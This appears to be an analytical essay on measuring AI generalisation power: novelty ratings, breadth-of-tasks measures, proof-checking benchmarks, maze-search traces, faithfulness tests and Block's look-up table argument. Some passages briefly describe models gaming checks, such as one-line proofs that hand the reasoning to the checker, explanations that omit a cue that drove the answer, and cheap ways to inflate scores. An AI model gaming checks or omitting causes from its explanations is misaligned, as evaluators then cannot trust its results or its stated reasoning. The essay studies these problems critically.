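The wording combines two kinds of novelty that don't always occur together. The forty-digit sum in base nine, for example, is a new question but a familiar kind of task, so raters would rate it high if they thought about the particular question and low if they thought about the task.

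Atypicality also has the same value for every system. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), which uses the same rubrics, explains that the ratings describe what a fully competent solver needs to answer correctly. A fixed rating makes sense for logical reasoning, because an argument has the same number of steps whoever follows it, but novelty depends on what each system has already encountered. GPT-4o rates the text of the question without searching any system's training data.

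The way the researchers select questions also mixes novelty with other kinds of difficulty. At atypicality level 1, they keep only questions whose other demands are all at most 1, while at level 4 the other demands can be as high as 4. Atypicality is also strongly correlated with many of the other demands across the collection. A model whose performance did not depend on how common a question was could therefore still produce a falling curve, because the more unusual questions were harder in other ways. To isolate novelty, a tester would have to vary atypicality while holding the other demands fixed, for example by using only questions that need level-2 reasoning and level-2 knowledge.

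### How well the ratings predict success

Zhou and colleagues also used the ratings to predict which questions a model would get right. For each of 15 language models, the newest from early 2025, they trained a separate program on the question ratings and the model's results. They tested each program on questions, on tasks, and on whole benchmarks that were left out of its training.

The measure of success is AUROC, the chance that a question the model solved gets a higher prediction than one it failed. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows results for a simplified predictor that uses only six of the ratings. On average, it scored 0.01 to 0.03 lower than the full version.

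| Model | Questions solved | New questions, known tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 41% | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o | 71% | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| o1-mini | 77% | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| o1 | 84% | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.74 |

The predicted probabilities of success for GPT-4o differed from its actual success rates by about one percentage point on known tasks and six points on new benchmarks. According to the preprint, the full predictor ranked questions from known tasks about as well as the best alternatives did, and clearly better on new tasks and benchmarks. Those alternatives included language models trained specifically to predict the results.

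This is good evidence that the ratings capture features that many benchmarks share, but it is not evidence about generalisation power. The tasks that the paper describes as out of distribution were outside the data used to train the predictor, but the language model being predicted may have trained on any of them. The predictor could be right about GPT-4o's success on a new benchmark because GPT-4o had been trained extensively on that kind of question.

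Atypicality added little of its own to the predictions. It ranked tenth of the 19 ratings in importance and was not among the six in the simplified predictor. The most useful rating was whether a question requires solvers to know the limits of their own knowledge. Novelty may still be important, since the other ratings may carry much of the same information as atypicality. A predictor that used only atypicality, volume and unguessability still did fairly well.

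To check the ratings, the researchers asked five people to apply the rubrics to a sample of questions. Agreement between them averaged 0.83 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good, and ranged from 0.70 to 0.91 across the scales. The five then worked towards a consensus, and GPT-4o's ratings matched it with an average of 0.86. The preprint calls the 0.86 a rank correlation in one place and the agreement index in another. The difference matters because a rater who always went one level too high would still have a perfect rank correlation.

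Zhou and colleagues accept that there is no true level to check against and that people are not the final standard. Agreement among raters may be the best available check for reasoning or knowledge, but atypicality can be checked against how often something similar has appeared. Five people and GPT-4o could all rate a puzzle as unusual even if ten thousand copies of it are online. Searching a public training collection for a sample of the questions would test the scale directly, at least for models trained on that collection.

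### Performance across many tasks

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that the search for a scale of intelligence is a distraction and that evaluators should instead measure how broadly and reliably a model performs. They say testing for intelligence rests on three assumptions, and they keep only generality, the aim of building systems that handle many tasks. They drop stability, the belief that a fixed set of tasks represents what matters, and realism, the belief that one real property, intelligence, explains success.

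They illustrate this with three engineers who build robots for handball, badminton and polo. The first trains a robot on all three sports. The second assumes that handball and badminton are enough, so the robot fails at polo. The third looks for a single "athletic intelligence" behind all three and finds that the sports make incompatible demands. The example shows that one can aim for breadth without believing in an underlying trait. It does not show that no such trait exists, because it assumes the incompatibility.

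Dhar and colleagues also compare models' scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles with their results on more practical tests and on LMArena, which ranks models by human preference. The rankings differ considerably, which is a good reason not to choose a writing assistant by its ARC score. But this is a weak objection to ARC as a test of adaptation, because people who prefer one answer to another are rarely judging how well the model handled an unfamiliar rule.

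Their basic definition of generality is a model's average success over tasks drawn at random from a stated source *Q*. To show that many tasks give a better estimate than one, they consider *n* tasks with *m* questions each. With high probability, the gap between the average error on the test and the average error over *Q* is at most about

√((*C* + ln(*n*/*δ*)) / *m*) + √((*C* + ln(1/*δ*)) / *n*),

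where *C* reflects how flexible the class of models is and *δ* is the accepted risk that the limit fails. The left-hand term reflects having few questions per task, and the right-hand term reflects having few tasks. They then conclude that the gap shrinks like 1/√(*nm*), as if the test were simply one large pool of questions. That doesn't follow, because adding questions leaves the right-hand term unchanged.

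Suppose a model's true success rate varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and a tester uses 25 tasks with 100 questions each. The typical error in the estimated average is about 4 points (20/√25), because the tester has seen only 25 tasks. Treating the 2,500 questions as one pool would wrongly give an error of about 1 point. Even 10,000 questions per task would barely reduce the error, but using 100 tasks would halve it. Dhar and colleagues are right that testing on *n* tasks reduces the error by a factor of √*n* compared with one task.

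The result also assumes that the tasks are independent draws from *Q* and that the model's later tasks also come from *Q*. If the 25 tasks are all variations on spreadsheet work, they count as far fewer than 25 independent draws. The limit does not apply to kinds of task outside *Q*, much as ordinary generalisation error does not cover photographs from a new source.

Dhar and colleagues recognise that an average can hide important differences, since one model may fail only easy tasks and another only hard ones. They therefore propose a measure based on spread as well, and credit it to Hernández-Orallo and colleagues. But their formula is different:

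*S*² = ∫ (*h* − average *h*)² × *ψ*(*h*) d*h*.

This version penalises systems for solving harder tasks, so the 2021 formula is the better one to use. If one system solves everything up to difficulty 1 and another everything up to difficulty 4, the 2021 formula gives both a spread of 0. The new formula gives them spreads of about 0.3 and 2.3, so the weaker system counts as eight times as general.

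Even with that correction, breadth is a different quantity from generalisation power. Dhar and colleagues define generality as performance across tasks, not generalisation in the sense of learning theory. A model trained on a thousand kinds of task may be more useful than one that can adapt to a few unfamiliar ones, and a buyer with ordinary work should probably choose it. Their measure is well suited to that choice, but it can't be used to predict how the model will perform when the work changes.

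### Conditions for a single figure

A single figure for generalisation power needs an agreed scale of novelty, and for some figures the spacing of the levels matters as well as their order. On the four-level test, B has slightly more capability than A, 2.5 against 2.4. If testers decided that level 1 covered three times as wide a range as the others, A would have more, 4.2 against 3.9. Changing the spacing but not the order of the levels would not affect the ranking by 50% level, as long as the test continued until both systems fell below 50%. The 50% level is therefore the safer figure when people can agree which tasks are more novel but not by how much.

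Testers also have to keep difficulty constant as novelty rises, unless they can use a comparable system that has practised the tasks to measure the effect of difficulty and subtract it.

A single figure works only if one kind of novelty dominates. Suppose system E solves 80% of tasks that combine familiar skills in new ways and 20% of tasks with new rules, while system F does the opposite. If the scale puts new combinations at level 1 and new rules at level 2, E's success falls with novelty and F's rises. A falling curve cannot describe F, and if the levels are reversed, it cannot describe E. Two figures, one for each kind of novelty, would describe both systems accurately.

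Finally, testers have to state the mix of tasks within each level. If a system solves 80% of the spatial puzzles at level 3 and 20% of the word puzzles, its success rate at that level is 50% with equal numbers of each and 65% with three spatial puzzles for every word puzzle. Its 50% level would be 3 on the first test and higher on the second. ADeLe's ability scores have this weakness too. Repeating every question at a level equally often doesn't change them, but replacing those questions with others that have the same rating can. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on how the demands are correlated in the questions they chose.

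## Judging the reasoning instead of the result

Plotting success against novelty shows which tasks a system can solve, but not how it solves them. ADeLe's reasoning scale has the same limit, because it rates how much logical reasoning a question demands and then relies on whether the system answers correctly. An intrinsic measure is based on the reasoning itself.

A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. The same trick turns 13/34 into 1/4, which is wrong. If a test contains only 16/64 and is marked only on the answer, this pupil gets the same score as one who divides top and bottom by 16. A teacher who reads the working can tell them apart and predict who will fail on other fractions.

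The teacher can check step validity, which means that each step follows from what came before. Crossing out the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 fails this check. The teacher can also check consistency by rewording the question, for example as "what is 16 divided by 64?" Faithfulness, which means that the written steps reflect the process that produced the answer, is harder to check. A pupil who copies 1/4 from a neighbour and then writes out a correct division has valid steps but not faithful ones.

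### Checking each step of a proof

The validity of each reasoning step is easiest to measure in formal logic, where a program can check every line. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) present ProofGrid, a set of 15 tasks in which language models write, check and complete proofs. They tested 24 models, the newest from early 2026.

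They object that ordinary mathematics tests can give full marks to a bad argument. They cite a manual review of models' solutions to 455 problems from International Mathematical Olympiad shortlists. When OpenAI's o1 reached the right final answer, its full solution was correct only 12.5% of the time, compared with 14.3% for o3-mini and 0% for DeepSeek R1. These are old models, and the first two percentages may rest on very few answers, since they match one correct solution in eight and one in seven.

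ProofGrid's basic writing task has 400 problems. The model gets statements built from letters, such as "A or B" and "not A", and has to derive a conclusion by naming a rule for each step. The prompt explains the proof language in full. Three-quarters of the problems use at most three letters, so each of those has at most eight combinations of true and false.

A strict checker can reject a good argument over a slip in notation. In one problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro explained a correct strategy in English but then misread how the proof language groups a chain of "and"s. "P and Q and R" means "P and (Q and R)" in that language, so the left-hand part is P, but the model gave it as "P and Q", and the strict checker stopped there. Arkoudas and Batzoglou therefore built a lenient checker that repairs missing brackets, ignores double negatives and accepts "B and A" for "A and B". It still rejects any conclusion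 that does not follow logically from what the proof has established.

The table gives the percentage of proofs accepted for seven of the models. The last column is for a harder task with 300 problems.

| Model | Basic task, strict | Basic task, lenient | Harder task, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 | 99 | 72 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93 | 99 | 44 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84 | 98 | 53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60 | 94 | 33 |
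| DeepSeek R1 (May 2025) | 21 | 60 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33 | 46 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 15 | 1 |

Lenient checking raised a model's score on the basic task by 19 points on average. It helped most in the middle of the range, where models often found the right plan but could not write it down correctly. It also changed the ranking. Claude Sonnet 4 beat DeepSeek R1 by 12 points under the strict checker but lost by 14 under the lenient one. People have to decide which mistakes count as mistakes of reasoning, although a program can apply either standard without error.

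The harder task removes most of the notation. The model writes a claim and lists up to five earlier statements that it follows from, and a program checks that it follows. One easy problem states that A1 is true and gives seven more premises that lead step by step to A8. An automatic theorem prover took 16 intermediate steps and unnecessarily argued by contradiction. GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Grok-4 all found the same direct eight-step proof. Both proofs are valid, so they get the same validity score.

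The models did worst on problems with a hidden counting argument. In one family, a network joins points on the left to points on the right. At least half of each left point's links must be selected, but at most half of each right point's links may be. The numbers are chosen so that these requirements conflict, but no small group of statements is contradictory, so a proof has to combine information from the whole network. Every model solved fewer than 40% of these problems. Some of the easier families had larger problems, so size was not the obstacle.

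### Valid steps without much reasoning

Arkoudas and Batzoglou introduced the limit of five statements because OpenAI models had been writing one-line proofs that listed all the premises and stated that the conclusion followed from them. These proofs are valid, because the conclusion does follow, but they leave all the reasoning to the checking program. A test of step validity therefore needs a limit on the size of a step, which the test's designers have to choose.

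This limit also seems to leave a gap. In a family of problems named after the mathematician de Bruijn, the model must prove one statement of the form "if P, then Q", where P joins many conditions with "and". Under the rules as the paper states them, a model could assume P and conclude Q in one step, since P counts as one statement. Arkoudas and Batzoglou discuss a similar trick, in which a model merges its premises a few at a time. They report no attempts at it and suggest also limiting the number of joined conditions. Gemini 3.1 and GPT-5.2 solved every problem in this family, so the number of steps in their proofs is worth checking.

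Arkoudas and Batzoglou present ProofGrid as a test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems without relying on acquired knowledge. Its problems use bare letters, so knowledge of geometry or physics doesn't help, but knowledge of logic still does, and some of the problem families are standard tests for theorem provers. A developer could also train a model on millions of similar generated problems, rewarding it whenever the checker accepted its proof. ProofGrid therefore measures whether a model can write a valid proof, but not how much that proof differs from what the model saw in training.

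A written proof is also a result. As with a numerical answer, a model that had memorised the proof would get the same mark as one that worked it out. Proofs are much harder to guess than numbers, so the mark is better evidence of competence, but it doesn't show how the model produced the proof.

Even validity is hard to score when the reasoning isn't written in a formal language. Arkoudas and Batzoglou note that no known algorithm can reliably judge an arbitrary proof written in ordinary language. Researchers can ask experts to read the proofs, which is slow, or compare them with a reference proof, which can penalise a correct proof that uses a different argument.

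### Agreement between a model's own judgements

A model can write an invalid step but reject the same step when asked about it separately. For example, it might argue in a long proof that A must be true because B is true and A implies B. When asked separately whether A follows from those two facts, it correctly says no. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found many such contradictions. Their Epistemic Stability Index measures how well the inferences in a model's proofs agree with its separate judgements about what follows from what. They report high instability even in top models that did well on individual tasks.

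If a model rejects the bad step of a failed proof when shown that step alone, it knows the relevant rule but failed to apply it in a longer argument. Counting only failed proofs would not distinguish this model from one that does not know the rule.

A tester can measure consistency under rewording without a proof checker, by comparing a system's answers to equivalent versions of a question. The Alice problem, about counting brothers and sisters, allows this comparison because changing the numbers doesn't change the rule. GPT-4 was inconsistent, as its results varied widely between versions of the problem.

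Some disagreement between a model's answers to two versions of a question is due to chance. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering correctly each time, whatever the wording. It will be right both times in 49% of cases, wrong both times in 9%, and right only once in the other 42%, even though the wording makes no difference. Testers should also ask the identical question twice and count only the extra disagreement that rewording causes.

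A model can also be consistent and wrong, for example if it answers "yes" every time it is asked whether a proof is valid. In ProofGrid, models did very well when they only had to guess whether a proof was correct, but did worse when they had to justify the verdict in detail. Asking for reasons therefore exposes errors that comparing verdicts would miss.

### Written reasoning and the computation behind it

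*State over Tokens* (2025) argues that the text reasoning models write before they answer is an important part of the process that leads to the answer. People can sometimes read this text as a series of logical steps, but it is not a faithful explanation of the computation. These claims are compatible because text can help a model compute without having the same meaning for the model as for a reader.

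*Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training small language models from scratch to find paths through mazes of 30 by 30 cells. Each training example contained a maze, a trace of the A* algorithm searching it, and a correct path. A* is a standard search method that repeatedly explores the cell with the lowest estimated total path length, which is the number of steps taken to reach that cell plus the fewest that could remain if there were no walls.

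Because A* has exact rules, a program can replay a model's trace to find any illegal move, such as exploring a wall or returning to a finished cell, and check that the trace leads to the model's answer. One model, tested on the kind of maze it was trained on, solved 79.9% of the mazes, and 97.7% of its correct paths had a valid trace. Another, trained and tested on mazes with randomly placed walls, solved 56.2%, and 81.1% of its correct paths had a valid trace, while the other 18.9% followed faulty reasoning.

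The researchers then trained new models on the same mazes and paths, but paired each maze with the search trace from an unrelated maze. The table compares the results. Loop-free mazes have exactly one route between any two points, while caves have open chambers and loops.

| Practised mazes | Test mazes | Solved after matching traces | Valid traces among these | Solved after swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
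| Loop-free | Loop-free, same method | 79.9% | 97.7% | 83.3% |
| Loop-free | Loop-free, long corridors | 54.0% | 92.0% | 52.6% |
| Loop-free | Caves | 0.0% | – | 11.7% |
| Random walls | Random walls | 56.2% | 81.1% | 89.1% |
| Random walls | Loop-free | 40.8% | 89.0% | 45.8% |
| Random walls | Caves | 62.1% | 85.2% | 95.4% |

The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, yet they usually solved at least as many mazes as the others. Writing a search record for the wrong maze was still far better than writing none, since a model trained on loop-free mazes without traces solved only 10% of them.

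The ranking of the two models reverses when the trace is scored as well as the path. After training on mazes with random walls, the model with swapped traces finds a correct path in 95% of cave mazes, compared with 62% for the other model. When the trace must also be valid, the model with swapped traces scores 0% and the other scores 53%. In the "mirage" experiments with letter strings, some models similarly always gave the right final string but never the right intermediate one.

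Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that the swapped models generalise better to unfamiliar mazes. Their evidence is weaker than the 95% figure makes it seem. With random walls, the swapped model led by 33 points on both the caves and the mazes it had practised, so it was better at solving mazes in general, and novelty did not widen its lead. The model trained on loop-free mazes provides better evidence, since the swapped version was only 3 points ahead on familiar mazes but solved 11.7% of the caves, while the other solved none.

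They also varied the share of swapped traces, using a smaller training set. Swapping a few traces lowered accuracy, but swapping many brought it back to the original level or higher. They suggest that models benefit from the consistency of their traces rather than the meaning. One possible reason is that a model trained on matching traces relies on them, so one mistake in a long search can make its answer wrong, whereas a model trained only on irrelevant traces has to learn to find the path some other way.

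Further training that rewards only results can make a model's steps less valid even as its answers improve, though it doesn't always. The researchers used reinforcement learning to reward correct paths, regardless of the traces. For the model trained on random walls with matching traces, accuracy on that kind of maze rose from 56% to 89%, while the share of valid traces fell from 81% to 43%. But for the model trained on loop-free mazes, accuracy rose from 80% to 90% and validity stayed at about 98%.

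These models have about 380 million parameters and only solve mazes. The researchers also gave further training to an existing model with 8 billion parameters and got largely similar results. The results show that a model can benefit from written reasoning even when its content is irrelevant, so good answers are not evidence that the reasoning is faithful. They don't show that the written reasoning of leading models is meaningless.

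A more direct test of faithfulness is to change something that affects the answer and check whether it appears in the written reasoning. For example, a tester could add a note saying a colleague thinks the answer is C. If the model then chooses C far more often without citing the note, its explanations omit a cause of its answers. This test can catch omissions, but an explanation that cites the note could still be wrong about everything else.

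### Step quality on unfamiliar problems

Valid reasoning might still be a good sign that a system will cope with new tasks, as it was for the pupil who divided by 16. Valmeekam and colleagues tested a similar idea. They trained a model on loop-free mazes whose A* traces were 1,000 to 3,500 tokens long, then gave it mazes that needed shorter or longer searches. A token is a unit of text, here a coordinate, a cost or a command.

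| Length of the A* trace | Mazes solved | Valid traces among these |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 tokens | 72.8% | 93.2% |
| 1,000 to 3,500 (practised range) | 67.8% | 87.9% |
| 3,500 to 4,000 | 35.0% | 61.7% |
| 4,000 to 4,500 | 16.2% | 51.8% |

The model solved fewer of the longer mazes outside the practised range, and a smaller share of its correct answers had valid traces. Validity fell from 88% to 52% for the longest group. The extra chances for a mistake in longer traces would have lowered it only to about 78%, if every token carried the same risk and practised traces averaged 2,250 tokens. The model had learned to write traces in the style of A* without learning a method that works at any length.

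In this case, step validity gave a somewhat better warning than the results did. Even on practised mazes, 12% of correct answers had faulty traces, a sign that the model was not running A* reliably. But a tester who used validity to choose between training methods would have picked matching traces over swapped ones, and in most comparisons the model trained on matching traces solved fewer unfamiliar mazes. Whether a step is valid or faulty is good evidence only when the system depends on that step to reach the answer.

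The length of the written reasoning is no better a guide. A model trained on loop-free mazes wrote longer reasoning traces for harder mazes of that kind, with a rank correlation of 0.98. On mazes with random walls, none of which it could solve, the correlation was 0.02. Someone who had seen only the loop-free mazes might have concluded that the model does more reasoning on harder problems in general.

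Examining the network's internal activity could in principle show whether it recalled an answer or computed it. Researchers would first have to test such a method on models where they already know which of the two happened. Small models trained from scratch are suitable because researchers can include an answer in one model's training data and leave it out of another's. A method that tells those two cases apart might still fail on a large model, which can recall part of a solution and compute the rest.

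### Retrieving a procedure and composing a new one

Chollet distinguishes two activities that are both called reasoning. One is retrieving a known procedure and applying it to new values. The other is composing a procedure from known parts to solve a new kind of problem. His example is the equation *ax* + *b* = *c*. Most people learned a method for solving it at school, but someone who knew only how to add, subtract, multiply and divide could also work one out.

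Suppose two pupils solve 3*x* + 5 = 11. Both write 3*x* = 6 and then *x* = 2. One is following a method from last year's lessons, while the other has just realised that undoing the addition leaves a simpler problem. Their steps are equally valid, and both sets of steps may accurately show how the pupil reasoned. The pupils differ in what they knew before they started, and a reader can't determine that from the steps.

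The distinction between composing a method and retrieving one is also a matter of degree. The pupil who composes a method still retrieves subtraction and division, and a pupil with a good memory may also retrieve a general strategy such as "undo the last operation first". Whether we call the result new depends on how large the stored parts are. The same problem arose in deciding what counts as one node in the g-index, which compares solutions as diagrams.

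*LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a 2024 forum post, defines general reasoning as taking careful steps and using them in novel situations, which calls for both kinds of measure. A proof checker can assess the steps without any information about the model's training, but assessing their use in novel situations requires knowing what the model had encountered before, so that part of the definition is not intrinsic.

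The post itself relies on results. It cites failures at planning problems as evidence against general reasoning in language models. Its author later added that o1-preview scored much better, including on puzzles with disguised wording, and that this should shift opinion significantly towards general reasoning. Better scores on disguised puzzles are evidence that a model can apply its abilities more widely, but they don't establish that it reasoned carefully. A checker that replayed each plan move by move could show where failed plans first went wrong.

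### Block's look-up table

Philosophers had already asked whether results alone are enough to show that a system is intelligent. They usually discussed this using the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In 1981, Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* described a machine that would pass such a test without any intelligence.

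Block imagines a test that lasts an hour. Only finitely many conversations can be typed in that time, so a team of programmers could in principle list every one in which the machine's replies make sense. They might write the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. Each time the judge types a sentence, the machine picks a listed conversation that begins with everything typed so far and types the next line. The machine can answer anything sensibly, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of every reply.

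He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how it is produced. He rules out only some ways of producing the right behaviour, such as looking up stored replies. He does not require machines to think as people do, and he allows that Martians who behaved like us could be intelligent even if their minds worked very differently. By intelligence, he means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else.

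Block argues that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have intelligence of its own, even if engineers built those methods in. If his look-up machine makes a clever pun, by contrast, one of the programmers made that pun first. He draws this distinction in reply to the objection that all machines owe their abilities to their makers. He compares the look-up machine to a man who appears brilliant at chess because he plays two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves to the other board.

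Block's argument only requires the machine to be logically possible, even if nobody could build the table. If intelligence simply meant the capacity to respond sensibly, even an imaginary machine with that capacity would have to count as intelligent. Block considers an estimate of 10^15 meaningful 20-word sentences. At 100 sentences an hour, that gives 10^1500 possible hour-long conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe.

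Block also argues that a smaller machine might be enough. It could use a vocabulary of 850 words, store shared conversation openings only once, and imitate a person who gets bored and stops paying attention. It could fill the gaps with tricks like those of ELIZA, a 1960s program that turned people's remarks into questions. These changes shrink the table, but he accepts that it would still grow explosively as the test got longer.

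Another objection is that the programmers have to know how long the test will last. Block replies that people have a limit too, since nobody could pass a test lasting 500 years. The claim that a person would go on forever with unlimited memory and no need to die is a claim about the mechanisms inside the person, which is the kind of fact that Block says we need.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed amending the definition so that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly without explosive growth in the resources needed. Block thinks this concedes his point, because it adds a condition on what happens inside the machine. He also doubts that the condition is right. A clever version of the table might meet it if a machine only has to postpone the explosion for long enough, and human minds might fail it if the explosion has to be avoided entirely.

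### Whether new tasks defeat the table

New tasks can expose a look-up table only if the table is incomplete. Block's programmers have already written a reply to everything a judge could type during the hour-long test, including a puzzle invented on the spot, so no question is new to the machine even if the questions are kept secret.

Chollet's formula gives the table a score close to 0, because the table holds the solution before the test begins and its developer-aware generalisation difficulty is therefore close to 0. A person who gave the same answers without having them in advance would score higher. Under Chollet's measure, as in Block's argument, two systems with identical behaviour can be judged differently. A table that came about by a cosmic accident, a case Block mentions in a footnote, would also score close to 0, because the formula counts what the system holds at the start, regardless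 of how it got there.

The size of the table matters for real machines, even if it is irrelevant to Block's argument. A single frame in ARC-AGI-3 is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours, so there are about 10^4,932 possible frames. The hidden games produce only a tiny fraction of these, but someone who has not seen the games doesn't know which frames to store. A machine that relies on an incomplete table fails when a task falls outside it. Good results on new tasks are therefore strong evidence that a real machine is not just looking up answers.

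Correct sums in base nine are much weaker evidence against stored procedures than against stored answers, since one short procedure for carrying handles every such sum. To rule out stored procedures, testers need tasks that require a new one, and they need to know which procedures the model already had.

Another of Block's machines stores the position and speed of every particle in your body and calculates what you would type. It needs no list of replies, and it could handle every new problem that you could, so it would have as much generalisation power as you do. But Block thinks it is arguably not intelligent, because it works out the movements of particles and not the answers to questions. I therefore think that even a perfect test of generalisation power might not show whether a system thinks.

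### Choosing between the measures

The measures differ in what a tester has to have, and each leaves a different opening for developers who want a better score.

| Measure | What it needs | What it misses | How to raise the score cheaply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step validity | Steps that a program or expert can check | Whether the method was already stored | Write steps so large that the checker does the work |
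| Consistency | Several equivalent versions of each question | Errors that all versions share | Give the same answer to everything |
| Faithfulness | A way to find out what caused the answer | Whether the reasoning was any good | Learn to mention whatever testers look for |
| Success on new tasks | Evidence that the tasks are new to the system | Why the system succeeded | Practise on imitations of the test |

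Intrinsic measures are especially hard for outsiders to apply because they may not have access to the full intermediate text. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) points out that production models may show users only a summary of it. An outsider who finds a faulty step in a summary can't tell whether the original contained it, and a clear summary can hide a muddled original. Outsiders can more easily observe success on new tasks, but they then have to establish that the tasks are new.

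Generalisation power is about what a system can handle, so success on new tasks measures it more directly than the quality of the reasoning does. If a model solves unfamiliar mazes after writing nonsensical reasoning, a score of zero would be odd. Someone who needs a proof, a medical justification or a legal argument should also care about the steps, because the argument is part of what they are asking for.

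Intrinsic measures can also help explain a failure. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* reports an argument by the AI researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken that failures on long tasks may only reflect unreliability. If a system gets each step right 95% of the time, it will complete a familiar five-step task without error in 77% of attempts but a new 15-step task in only 46% (0.95^15), even if every step is equally familiar. Finding the first invalid step in each attempt would help distinguish unreliability from a lack of the right method. Errors scattered across the steps at a steady rate suggest unreliability, while repeated failures at the one step that needs a new idea suggest that the system has reached the limit of what it can adapt to.
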